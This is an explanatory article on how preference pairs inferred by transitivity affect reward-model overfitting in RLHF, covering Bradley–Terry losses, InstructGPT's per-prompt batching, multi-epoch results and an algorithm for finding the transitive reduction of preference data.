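# Transitivity leakage in preference data and the overfitting of reward models

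## What is a preference pair, and when can it be inferred from others?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces human judges, who could not read every response from the last step. When it misjudges their preferences,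 training pushes the language model towards responses that it wrongly scores highly.

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. Some pairs can be inferred from others. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, then they also prefer A to C, if their preferences are transitive. Transitivity leakage means treating such inferred pairs as new examples. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a study of scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported strong overfitting when they trained on such pairs.

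### From ratings to pairs, and from pairs to scores

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), pairs are attractive because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to give a calibrated score. The most direct way to get a pair is to show someone two responses and ask which they prefer. Interfaces often offer a graded scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers usually keep only the direction of the preference.

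Asking about every pair takes many questions, however. It takes less work to have the person rank several responses, or rate each one alone, and have a program derive the pairs from the ranks or ratings. Lambert describes a practice common with UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each prompt, in which developers form a single pair from the highest-rated response and one randomly chosen lower-rated response. The program can also write out every pair that the ratings allow, including those that can be inferred from others.

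To turn pairs into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response i to response j as

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_i and r_j are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

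Training then consists of making the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the computer works out the loss,

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

and changes the model's parameters a little so as to reduce it. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Pairs that the model has the wrong way round therefore pull hardest on the parameters, but the loss never quite reaches zero, and even a pair in the right order goes on pulling its two scores slightly apart.

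Accuracy is a cruder measure than the loss. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher score, by any margin, and guessing gets half of all pairs right. Training accuracy is the share of correct pairs among those used to fit the model, and test accuracy is the share among pairs held back. A model overfits when it picks up peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, and the usual symptom is a training accuracy well above the test accuracy. If a model gets 80% of its training pairs right and 65% of its test pairs, the accuracy gap is 15 percentage points. Lambert notes that the most common practice with reward models is to go through the training data only once to avoid overfitting.

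### Five responses, ten pairs

A preference relation is transitive if anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A pair is inferable if its label follows in this way from other pairs in the dataset, either in one step or through a longer chain.

Suppose one person rates five responses to the same prompt, A to E, and gives them 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. No two ratings are equal, so the responses can be ranked from A (first) to E (last), and a program can form ten pairs from that ranking. In the table below, the rank distance is how many places apart the two responses are, and the score gap is the difference between their ratings.

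| Pair (preferred response first) | Rank distance | Score gap | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | nothing else |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | nothing else |
| C–D | 1 | 2 | nothing else |
| D–E | 1 | 2 | nothing else |
| A–C | 2 | 3 | A–B, B–C |
| B–D | 2 | 3 | B–C, C–D |
| C–E | 2 | 4 | C–D, D–E |
| A–D | 3 | 5 | A–B, B–C, C–D |
| B–E | 3 | 5 | B–C, C–D, D–E |
| A–E | 4 | 7 | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E |

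Four of the ten pairs are adjacent, meaning that the two responses are next to each other in the ranking, and the other six can be inferred from those four. An adjacent pair cannot be inferred from the other pairs. Inferring B–C, for example, would require a chain from B to C through a response ranked between them, and there is none. Without the B–C label, the other nine labels fit both the order A, B, C, D, E and the order A, C, B, D, E.

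The score gaps also add up along the chain, so the gap of 7 between A and E is the sum 2 + 1 + 2 + 2. A program that keeps only the four adjacent pairs and their gaps can therefore calculate how far apart the person placed any two responses.

A ranking of K responses without ties yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, the full set, of which K−1 are adjacent. Four responses give 6 pairs, 3 of them adjacent. Five give 10 and 4, as above, and nine give 36 and 8. The non-adjacent pairs can be inferred from the adjacent ones, and their share of the full set is (K−2)/K, which grows from half at K = 4 to 60% at K = 5 and 78% at K = 9. These sizes are realistic, since Lambert cites rankings of four to nine responses per prompt in one of the early, influential applications of RLHF.

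A reward model's rankings are transitive whatever its training data, because it gives each response a single number. If it scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C, so a model that orders the four adjacent pairs correctly orders all ten correctly. Ordering the six inferable pairs correctly does not guarantee this. For example, a model that ranks the responses A, C, B, D, E gets all six right but reverses B and C.

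### Derived pairs and separately judged pairs

Whether an inferable pair adds anything to a dataset depends on where its label came from. In the example, nobody compared A with C. A program subtracted 6 from 9 and recorded the result. A–C is a derived pair, meaning that a program computed its label from a ranking or from ratings, and it contains no judgement beyond the ratings. The adjacent pairs are derived too, but they are the shortest way to write the whole ranking as pairs.

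Statisticians call splitting rankings into pairs "rank-breaking", and they knew its dangers well before anyone trained reward models for chatbots. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, point out that the usual algorithms assume independent comparisons, but pairs from a single ranking depend on one another. Ignoring this dependence can make the estimates inconsistent, meaning they may not converge to the true values however much data is collected. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) acknowledges that the full set of pairs from a ranking is not independently generated, but analyzes the pairs as if they were independent. Neither paper deals with neural networks or with overfitting in the sense above. They establish only that ten pairs derived from one ranking don't provide ten independent observations.

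If a person who preferred A to B and B to C later compares A and C directly, the third choice is new evidence even when it matches what transitivity predicts, because it could have gone the other way. Suppose the person would pick A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two score differences add, so the person would pick A over C about 84% of the time and C over A about one time in six. Deleting the separately judged pair as redundant would therefore discard an observation.

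*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by checking whether their pairwise comparisons of three items are transitive. The check works only because the annotator could have given intransitive answers. Three pairwise choices among three items have eight possible outcomes. Six are transitive, as *Measurements of Rationality* sets out, and two are cycles, so someone who tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Labels computed from ratings can never form a cycle, because numbers are ordered, so their consistency is no evidence that the rater was careful.

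*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports an experiment in which 94 students compared motives two at a time and could also answer that both were equally important. About 60% of them never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%, though one participant reached 55%. Random answers would have produced a rate of about 52%, because three possible answers to each comparison give 27 patterns for three motives, 14 of them intransitive. Close calls between long, similar chatbot responses may well produce more violations than comparisons of motives, but these figures suggest that transitivity is a good guide to what a single person will choose, though not a guarantee.

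### Cyclic preferences

Human preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, this may happen in a single person when different motivations mix within the same test. Motivations can clearly mix in preference data for AI systems, since one response can be more accurate than another but less helpful. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes how to build cycles deliberately from UltraFeedback, whose annotations cover four qualities, by choosing three responses such that each beats another on a different quality. Cycles built this way don't show how often annotators produce them on their own.

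A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labelers whose rankings come from a certain family of random models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three majority labels has its lowest loss when all three scores are equal, and no assignment of scores gets more than two of the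 three labels right.

Preferences within a cycle cannot be safely inferred from one another. If the five-response example also included a separate judgement that E is better than A, a chain of preferences would lead from every response to every other. Transitivity would then imply both that B is better than D and that D is better than B. Anyone who wants to prune a dataset has to deal with its cycles and ties first. Inference is safest within one person's ranking of responses to one prompt by one criterion. Bao and colleagues stayed within those bounds by comparing ratings by the same scientist and keeping novelty, feasibility and probability of being true separate, so no cycle could arise.

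### The two forms of transitivity leakage

In machine learning, leakage usually means that information from the test data has entered training, so a model can do well on the test by memory. *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval* (2022) cites a case in which 81% of the test questions were paraphrases of training questions, which favoured models that had memorised the training data.

Transitivity can produce the same result less visibly. If A–B and B–C are training pairs and A–C is a test pair, the training data already determine the test label, even though no pair occurs twice. This is transitivity leakage between training and test data. There is a precedent outside preference learning, in research on models that learn relations such as "every X is a Y", which are also transitive. *New Embedded Representations and Evaluation Protocols for Inferring Transitive Relations* (2018)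 examines a test on which a trained model had reached 90.6% accuracy. Chaining together the relations in the training data, without any learning, gave 88.2%.

Preference data can also leak between the training and test sets in simpler ways. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports an error in its first version, where 74% of the test replies were paired with replies in the training data. The error did not involve transitivity, but the cause was similar in that the data was split as if related rows were unrelated.

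The other form, transitivity leakage within the training data, occurs when a reward model is trained on all ten pairs from the five ratings as if they were independent judgements. It involves no test pair. Each response appears in four training pairs, whereas in the four adjacent pairs A and E appear once and B, C and D twice. "Leakage" is a loose word for this, and "transitivity leakage" is a descriptive label that Bao and colleagues do not use in their account of the effect. They write of "inferable pairs" and "overfitting", and use "leakage" only for the risk that scientists' own hypotheses would reach the language models that were supposed to generate new ones.

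The two forms of leakage need separate names because they can have opposite effects on the gap between training and test accuracy. Leakage between training and test data makes the test easier, which raises test accuracy and narrows the gap. Bao and colleagues, however, attributed a wide gap to the inferable pairs within their training data.

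## Why would inferable pairs make a reward model overfit?

When Bao and colleagues included inferable pairs, training accuracy came close to 90% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. This is puzzling because a reward model that ranks the four adjacent pairs from A to E correctly also ranks the six inferable pairs correctly. If the inferable pairs make a model worse, they must do so by changing how it trains.

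Inferable pairs change how often the model is trained on each response, how hard training pushes each score, and how many labels are wrong when the rater makes a mistake. The example is small enough to work these out by hand, and the calculations below treat the five scores as numbers that training can move separately. In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters, so a push on one response also moves the scores of similar texts, which a reward model needs in order to generalise.

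### Repetition

Each of the five responses appears in four pairs in the full set, but in only 1.6 of the adjacent pairs on average. For a ranking of K responses, these averages are K − 1 and 2(K − 1)/K, so the first grows with K while the second stays below 2. With nine responses, they are 8 and about 1.8.

The full set also means more updates. Training usually processes a fixed number of pairs at a time, called a batch, and uses the gradient to adjust the parameters once per batch in the direction that reduces the loss on those pairs. With 64 pairs to a batch, a thousand rankings of five responses give 10,000 pairs and about 156 updates for the full set, but only 4,000 pairs and about 63 updates for the adjacent pairs. The full set therefore gives 2.5 times as many updates, or K/2 times as many for rankings of K responses.

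Suppose a program shuffles the ten pairs in among thousands of others. The model trains on A–C early, and the update raises A's score and lowers C's. The update may do this through a general feature, such as the clarity of A's reasoning, or through an odd phrase that occurs only in A. When A–D comes up a hundred updates later, A's score is already a little higher than it would be for an unseen text, and the new update strengthens whatever raised it. By the time A–E comes up, the model may rank the pair correctly because it has memorized A and E. Training accuracy has then risen, although the model has learned nothing more about what makes a response good.

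One pass through the full set is therefore roughly like four passes through a dataset in which each response occurs once, except that each response has a different partner each time. Training pushes C's score up in its pairs with D and E and down in its pairs with A and B, so repetition gives C no consistent signal. But it pushes A's score up in all four of its pairs and E's score down in all four.

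### Weighting

How hard a pair pushes follows from the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. Differentiating it shows that a small training step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score in proportion to

1 − σ(d) = σ(−d).

This push is ½ when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred response's score is 2 higher, and 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

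If all five scores start out equal, each pair pushes its winner's score up and its loser's score down with a strength of ½. In the full set, A wins four pairs, for a total push of +2. B wins three and loses one, for +1, and C wins two and loses two, for 0. D and E get −1 and −2. In the adjacent pairs, A wins once, for +½, and E loses once, for −½. B, C and D each win one pair and lose one, so their pushes cancel.

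| First push on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, total | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Adjacent pairs, total | +½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Full set, divided by 10 pairs | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Adjacent pairs, divided by 4 pairs | +0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The best and worst responses get four times as much push from the full set as from the adjacent pairs, or 1.6 times as much if the program averages the loss over the pairs. If a model memorises texts, it should therefore memorise those at the two ends of a ranking most readily. But the same numbers can also support using the full set, because its first step already puts all five responses in the right order, whereas the first step on the adjacent pairs leaves B, C and D tied.

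The extra weight also fades as training proceeds. Reward differences add up along a ranking, so if the model scores each response in a ranking from A to E one point above the next, it scores A four points above E, and the pair A–E hardly changes the model any more.

| Lead between neighbours | Push at rank distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Share of all push from the six inferable pairs |
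|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Once neighbours are 2 apart, the inferable pairs still make up 60% of the dataset but supply only 11% of the push, which counts against a strong effect from weighting alone. Weighting could still matter early in training, before the model has separated the responses, and that early period may be much of a single-epoch run (one pass through the data).

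The calculation changes with the loss that Bao and colleagues used, which takes the size of the score gap into account:

−log σ(d − λm),

where m is the score gap and λ, the margin weight, is a setting for which they tried values from 0 to 1. Lambert traces this kind of loss to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and notes that the developers of Llama 3 dropped the margin because it brought less and less improvement at larger scale. With λ = 1 and equal scores, the pair A–B (a gap of 2) pushes with 0.88 and A–E (a gap of 7) with 0.999, where the plain loss gives ½ for both. The total first push on A is then 3.8 in the full set and 0.88 in the adjacent pairs.

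More importantly, the distant pairs keep pushing strongly for longer. The gap m is the difference between two ratings, so the new loss is the ordinary loss applied to each score minus λ times that response's rating. Suppose λ = 1 and the model has learned to score the responses exactly as the person rated them, at 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. Every pair is now in the right order, most of them by a wide margin. Yet d − m is zero for all ten pairs, so each pushes with ½ and the totals are again +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. The inferable pairs begin to push less only when the model has spread the scores more widely than the ratings. Weighting could therefore have done more harm in Bao and colleagues' experiments than under the plain loss, if the runs that overfitted used a large margin weight.

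### Mistakes in the ratings

Suppose E is the worst of the five responses, but the rater misreads the scale and puts it first. The recorded ranking is E, A, B, C, D. In the full set of pairs, E wrongly beats all four others, so 4 of the 10 labels are wrong. The adjacent pairs are E–A, A–B, B–C and C–D, and only the first of these 4 labels is wrong.

If the rater only swaps the neighbours B and C, the full set instead has the lower error rate, with 1 wrong label in 10, while the adjacent pairs still have 1 in 4.

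When a single response is ranked d places from where it belongs, d labels are wrong in the full set, but only one is wrong among the adjacent pairs. The full set therefore has the larger share of wrong labels if d is greater than K/2, which for five responses means three places or more. This explains both cases. Raters presumably confuse neighbours far more often than they confuse the best response with the worst. If so, the full set usually has the smaller share of wrong labels, and label errors are a poor general explanation of why training on it would do harm.

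The rare large mistakes could still matter because the full set copies them. All four labels about E come from one wrong rating, so no correct label about E contradicts them. Had the rater judged the ten pairs separately, a mistake on E–A would have left three chances to get E right. With the full set, the first push on E is +2 when it should be −2. The adjacent pairs also push E in the wrong direction, but with a strength of ½. A network that has otherwise learned to recognise good responses can fit the full set's labels about E only by memorising something peculiar to E's text.

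### The overfitting in InstructGPT

Developers encountered the problem years before Bao and colleagues did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a family of language models that preceded ChatGPT. In earlier work, labelers compared two responses at a time. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then converted each ranking into every pairwise comparison it implied. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

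The researchers first shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. They attributed this to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same labeling task. They explain in a footnote that if each pair is a separate data point, each response may contribute to K − 1 separate gradient updates, which here means between three and eight. Their reward models already tended to overfit after one epoch, so they reasoned that repeating data within an epoch would have the same effect.

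Their cure kept every pair. They put all the pairs from a prompt into the batch together, as a single element. The network reads each of the K responses once, the program works out the loss for all K(K−1)/2 pairs from those K scores, and it divides the total by the number of pairs:

loss for one prompt = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the model no longer overfitted, and both accuracy and loss on the validation data (examples held back to check progress) improved a great deal. They give no figures for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown. The new arrangement was also much cheaper, since the network reads each of nine responses once rather than eight times.

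In the A-to-E example, when the pairs are scattered across updates, two updates raise C's score and two lower it, and each of the four changes the network a little. When the pairs are grouped into one update, the four effects on C cancel before any parameter changes. A's four pairs all raise its score, and grouping combines them into one step, after which A doesn't appear again until the next epoch.

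Grouping the pairs stopped the overfitting even though the inferable pairs were still there. This is the best evidence available on the cause, because grouping leaves two of the candidates in place. Dividing the loss on all ten pairs by the same number doesn't change their relative weights, so from equal scores A still gets twice the push of B. A misplaced response also still makes the same share of the labels wrong. So neither the weighting within a ranking nor the spread of mistakes can have been sufficient to cause the overfitting, and repeated updates are the most natural explanation.

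That isn't quite the only explanation, however, because the new arrangement also changed other things. Before, a prompt with nine responses supplied six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, and so had six times the influence. Afterwards, every prompt counted equally. The updates also became fewer and larger. OpenAI's final reward model used batches of 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs, so one epoch took only about 500 updates. The number of updates itself matters because OpenAI trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that updates are roughly similar in size whether the gradient is large or small. Ten updates on one pair each can therefore move the parameters much further than one update on the same ten pairs.

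Two observations in the paper's appendix make repetition the more likely cause. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference to the reward model, but training for several epochs quickly led to overfitting, with an obvious deterioration on the validation data. If the total change in the parameters were the cause, larger updates should have done some harm too. However, a 50% change is small compared with the several-fold increase in updates that shuffled pairs can bring.

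Each scientist in Bao and colleagues' study rated five hypotheses, so unequal numbers of responses can explain little of the accuracy gap. Repeated updates could explain much more of it, if the researchers shuffled their pairs in the usual way. Dropping the inferable pairs cuts the number of times the model processes each response from 4 to an average of 1.6 per epoch. Grouping the pairs would have cut it to 1 without discarding any.

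### Grouping in later work

Per-prompt batching has since become standard. Lambert describes it as typical to put all of a prompt's comparisons in the same training batch and average them, because this reduces overfitting to individual prompts and stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss.

*Cheems* (2025), which describes a set of Chinese reward models, goes further. Its data has several responses to each prompt, which annotators have only partly ordered. The training program places all of a prompt's responses in one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches. No response appears in more than one batch, but responses in different batches are never compared, so the model may miss some pairs, inferable or not. The developers accepted this loss to avoid processing the same text twice, partly to save computation.

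It is also possible to train on a ranking without forming pairs at all. Lambert describes a loss based on the Plackett–Luce model, which the developers of the Starling language models used. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks A from all five responses, then B from the remaining four, and so on. Each choice has the probability

e^(r_chosen) / (sum of e^r over the responses still available),

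and the probability of the ranking is the product of these. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model again. With five equal scores, the first pushes on A to E come to +0.80, +0.55, +0.22, −0.28 and −1.28. The last is the largest because E loses every one of the four real choices. As in the full set, the first step puts all five responses in the right order. But the ranking enters training as one observation, and the question of which pairs to leave out doesn't arise.

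### Training for more than one epoch

If training on the same responses again causes overfitting, a second epoch should cause it even when the data contain no inferable pairs. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, says that reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed during a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones.

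Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found something quite different in *RewardBench 2*, a test that mostly requires a reward model to score the one correct response above three others. To see how training choices affect the result, they trained reward models for one, two and three epochs, with two starting models, two collections of preference pairs and three learning rates. The table gives the average score in each setting.

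| Starting model | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

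A second epoch helped in four of the five settings, though in one of them the gain was only 0.3 points, which may well be noise. A third never improved on the second, and at the highest learning rate every additional epoch did harm. This is probably because another epoch lets the model learn more of the general patterns in the data but also memorise more of the particulars. At a low learning rate the model still has a lot to learn after one pass, so the benefit outweighs the memorisation, whereas at a high rate it has already learned most of what it can use. In a later and broader comparison by Malik and colleagues, eight of the 18 best models had trained for two epochs.

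These results limit InstructGPT's explanation but don't contradict it. If most responses in these collections belong to a single pair, the model trains on each one only twice in two epochs, compared with three to eight times in one pass over OpenAI's shuffled pairs. The results also imply that the harm from inferable pairs should depend on the learning rate. With small enough updates, the extra repetitions in the full set might even help, as a second epoch did here.

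A reward model can also be suitable for its eventual purpose despite a lower test score. Malik and colleagues used two of the reward models from the third row to train language models by reinforcement learning. The reward model trained for three epochs had scored 49.8 on the benchmark and the one trained for one epoch had scored 55.6, but the resulting language models averaged 60.2 and 60.7 on nine tasks. The difference was larger when the reward models only had to pick the best of 16 ready-made responses, with averages of 48.0 and 51.5.

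Repetition can be beneficial in other kinds of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when language models learn to imitate long written chains of reasoning, repeating a small dataset improves their benchmark results more than adding new examples does. This held even though models trained for 16 epochs memorised their examples almost perfectly and their validation loss rose substantially. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a milder version of this. Their language models trained on demonstrations overfitted after one epoch, judging by validation loss, but people went on preferring the models' answers with further training. The team therefore trained them for 16 epochs, but trained its reward model for only one. Memorising a good answer word for word can still teach a language model how to write good answers, whereas a reward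 model that memorises which of two responses won learns little that helps it score a third.

### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined which pairs a reward model memorises, which none of the experiments above did. They used two public datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not the other 5. A pair's memorisation score was the average probability that the 20 models gave to the correct label, minus the average that the other 5 gave. For example, if the averages were 0.9 and 0.6, the score was 0.3.

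The models mainly memorised the easy pairs, those with a wide gap between the human ratings. In PRISM, the models ordered pairs they had trained on more confidently as the gap widened. For unseen pairs, the gap made hardly any difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because a good reward model would use general rules for easy pairs and memorise only the difficult ones.

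The finding is relevant to inferable pairs because score gaps add up along a ranking. An inferable pair always has a wider gap than any of the adjacent pairs it follows from, so the pairs with the widest gaps will often be inferable. PRISM contains many inferable pairs because users rated up to four responses in the opening turn of each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers trained on every pair of those responses. Inferable pairs therefore probably accounted for much of the memorisation, although the study sorted pairs by gap and not by whether they could be inferred.

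This seems to conflict with the calculation in which distant pairs stop influencing the model as soon as it has separated the responses. The loss may partly explain the conflict, since for PRISM the researchers added a margin that grew with the gap between ratings, and a margin keeps distant pairs influential for longer. It cannot be the full explanation, because the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where they had no ratings from which to compute a margin. The way memorisation is measured probably matters more. If training on a pair raises the probability of the correct label from 0.7 to 0.95, the pair counts as partly memorised, but the model would have ordered it correctly either way. Memorisation of this kind lowers the training loss but need not widen the accuracy gap.

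The models also memorised exceptions. For instance, they had learned to favour long responses, and when a person had preferred a very short one, they tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. A response that a rater misranked would be a similar exception, and up to K − 1 labels in the full set would reflect the error.

Validation accuracy peaked after one epoch on both datasets, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment after three epochs. On PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as one would expect if the model recognised texts it had already seen in training. In a shuffled full set, this recognition could begin during the first epoch, because most pairs would contain a response the model had already been trained on.

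Community Alignment is the more telling case because its pairs cannot be inferred from one another. Users only marked the best of four responses, so each choice gives three pairs, all containing the winner. No response both wins and loses, so there is no chain from which to infer another pair. The models still memorised the easy pairs and lost accuracy with further epochs, slightly more than on PRISM. These networks were small, with about a billion parameters, of which the researchers trained only 2%. When they repeated the experiment on PRISM with a network three times the size, it memorised slightly more. Inferable pairs may add to overfitting, but a reward model can overfit without them when it is trained on the same responses several times.

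## How is the smallest set of non-inferable pairs found?

For the ranking from A to E, the smallest set is the four adjacent pairs. Real preference data also contains ties, responses that nobody compared and contradictory judgements, so a program needs a more general method.

The standard method comes from graph theory. It treats each response as a point and draws an arrow from the preferred response to the rejected one in every pair. A path is a route that follows the arrows forwards, such as A→B→C. A pair is inferable if a path of two or more arrows also leads from its preferred response to its rejected one. Deleting the arrows for all inferable pairs leaves the transitive reduction. *The Transitive Reduction of a Directed Graph* (Aho, Garey and Ullman, 1972) introduced this concept and defines it as a graph with the fewest arrows that has a path from one point to another exactly where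 the original graph has one. For preference data, this is the smallest set of pairs from which every preference in the original data follows.

### The procedure

The program works on one group of pairs at a time. Each group contains one person's judgements of the responses to one prompt on one criterion, because inferences that combine judgements from different people or on different criteria are unreliable.

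```
for each group (one rater, one prompt, one criterion):
    arrows = every (preferred, rejected) pair, leaving out ties
    if the arrows contain a cycle:
        resolve it before going on
    for each response u:
        below[u] = all responses reachable from u along arrows
    for each arrow (u, v):
        if u has an arrow to some w, and v is in below[w]:
            mark (u, v) as inferable
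    keep the unmarked arrows
```

In the full set of ten pairs, the program marks A–D as inferable because A also has an arrow to B, and D is below B. It keeps B–C because B's other arrows lead to D and E, and C isn't below either of them.

Weisstein's *Transitive Reduction* gives a shorter rule for a strict order, which keeps the pair a–b only if no c comes between a and b. This works when the data contains every pair that the order implies. If the data contains only A–B, B–C, C–D and A–D, the last pair follows from the other three, but a program that looks for a single item between A and D won't find one, because neither A–C nor B–D is in the data. The procedure above finds the chain because it lists everything below B, however many steps away.

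Aho, Garey and Ullman proved that the best algorithm for finding a transitive reduction takes about as long as the best algorithm for listing which points can be reached from which. The running time matters for graphs with many thousands of points. A ranking of nine responses has at most 36 arrows, so finding its reduction takes negligible time compared with training a model.

### Why there is only one answer

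If the arrows contain no cycle, there is exactly one smallest set, and the program finds it regardless of the order in which it examines the arrows.

Every unmarked arrow is needed. A set that leaves out an unmarked arrow from X to Y could imply that X is better than Y only through a chain that passes through some third response Z. But then X would be above Z and Z above Y in the original data too, so the program would have marked the arrow.

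The unmarked arrows are also sufficient to infer every deleted pair. The longest path between the ends of a deleted pair, such as A→B→C→D→E for A–E, contains no shortcuts, because replacing a shortcut with the longer route would make the path longer still. The program therefore kept every arrow on the path, and A–E follows from those arrows.

For a ranking of K responses without ties, the unmarked arrows are the K − 1 adjacent pairs.

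### Lists that are not in order of preference

Keeping each consecutive pair in a list of responses, as Bao and colleagues did with their five hypotheses, gives the minimal set only if the list is sorted by preference and contains no ties.

Suppose a list contains A, B and C in that order, and that A beats B and C beats B. The arrows for both consecutive pairs end at B, so no directed path connects A and C, and either could be the better response.

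The loss can be larger with five responses. Suppose responses A to E, rated 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, appear on the screen in the order C, A, E, B, D. The consecutive pairs, with the preferred response first, are A–C, A–E, B–E and B–D. All four could be inferred from other pairs in the full set, and the shortcut has discarded all four pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. Of the 120 possible rankings, 16 fit the remaining labels, whereas only one fits the adjacent pairs. If the screen order is random, the consecutive pairs determine just over five of the ten labels on average, including their own four.

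This mistake is easy to miss because a check for redundancy won't catch it. Whatever the order of the list, no consecutive pair can be inferred from the others, because each pair is the only link between its two responses. The program therefore also has to check that the discarded labels follow from those it kept.

When people rate the same responses by several criteria, a single ranking may not fit all of them. Bao and colleagues' loss function, for example, compares the same two hypotheses on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. A scientist may rank five hypotheses differently on each criterion, since the most novel hypothesis is often not the most probable. The remedy is to find a separate minimal set for each criterion and to ignore the other two criteria when training on a pair from that set.

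### Ties

Even in a sorted list, keeping only consecutive pairs can lose non-inferable preferences when some ratings are equal. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have ratings of 8, 6, 6 and 3. Of the five strict preferences, only A–D can be inferred from the others, so the minimal set is A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D. A program that keeps consecutive pairs and discards ties keeps only A–B and C–D. These two labels also fit the order C, D, A, B, which places the worst response above the best.

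Suppose responses A to E have ratings of 7, 7, 4, 4 and 4. A and B each beat C, D and E, which gives six strict pairs. No response lies between the two groups, so none of these pairs can be inferred from the others, and all six are necessary. The shortcut keeps only B–C, which removes A, D and E from the training data.

In general, let n₁ be the number of responses with the highest rating, n₂ the number with the next highest, and so on. The minimal set then has

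n₁n₂ + n₂n₃ + n₃n₄ + …

pairs, because each response needs an arrow to every response one level below it. The shortcut keeps only one pair for each step down from one level to the next.

| Ratings, sorted | All strict pairs | Minimal set | Consecutive pairs without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 6, 4, 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 6, 6, 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

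Ties can therefore make the minimal set larger than K − 1, even though they reduce the number of strict pairs. They also leave fewer pairs to remove, and none in the last row.

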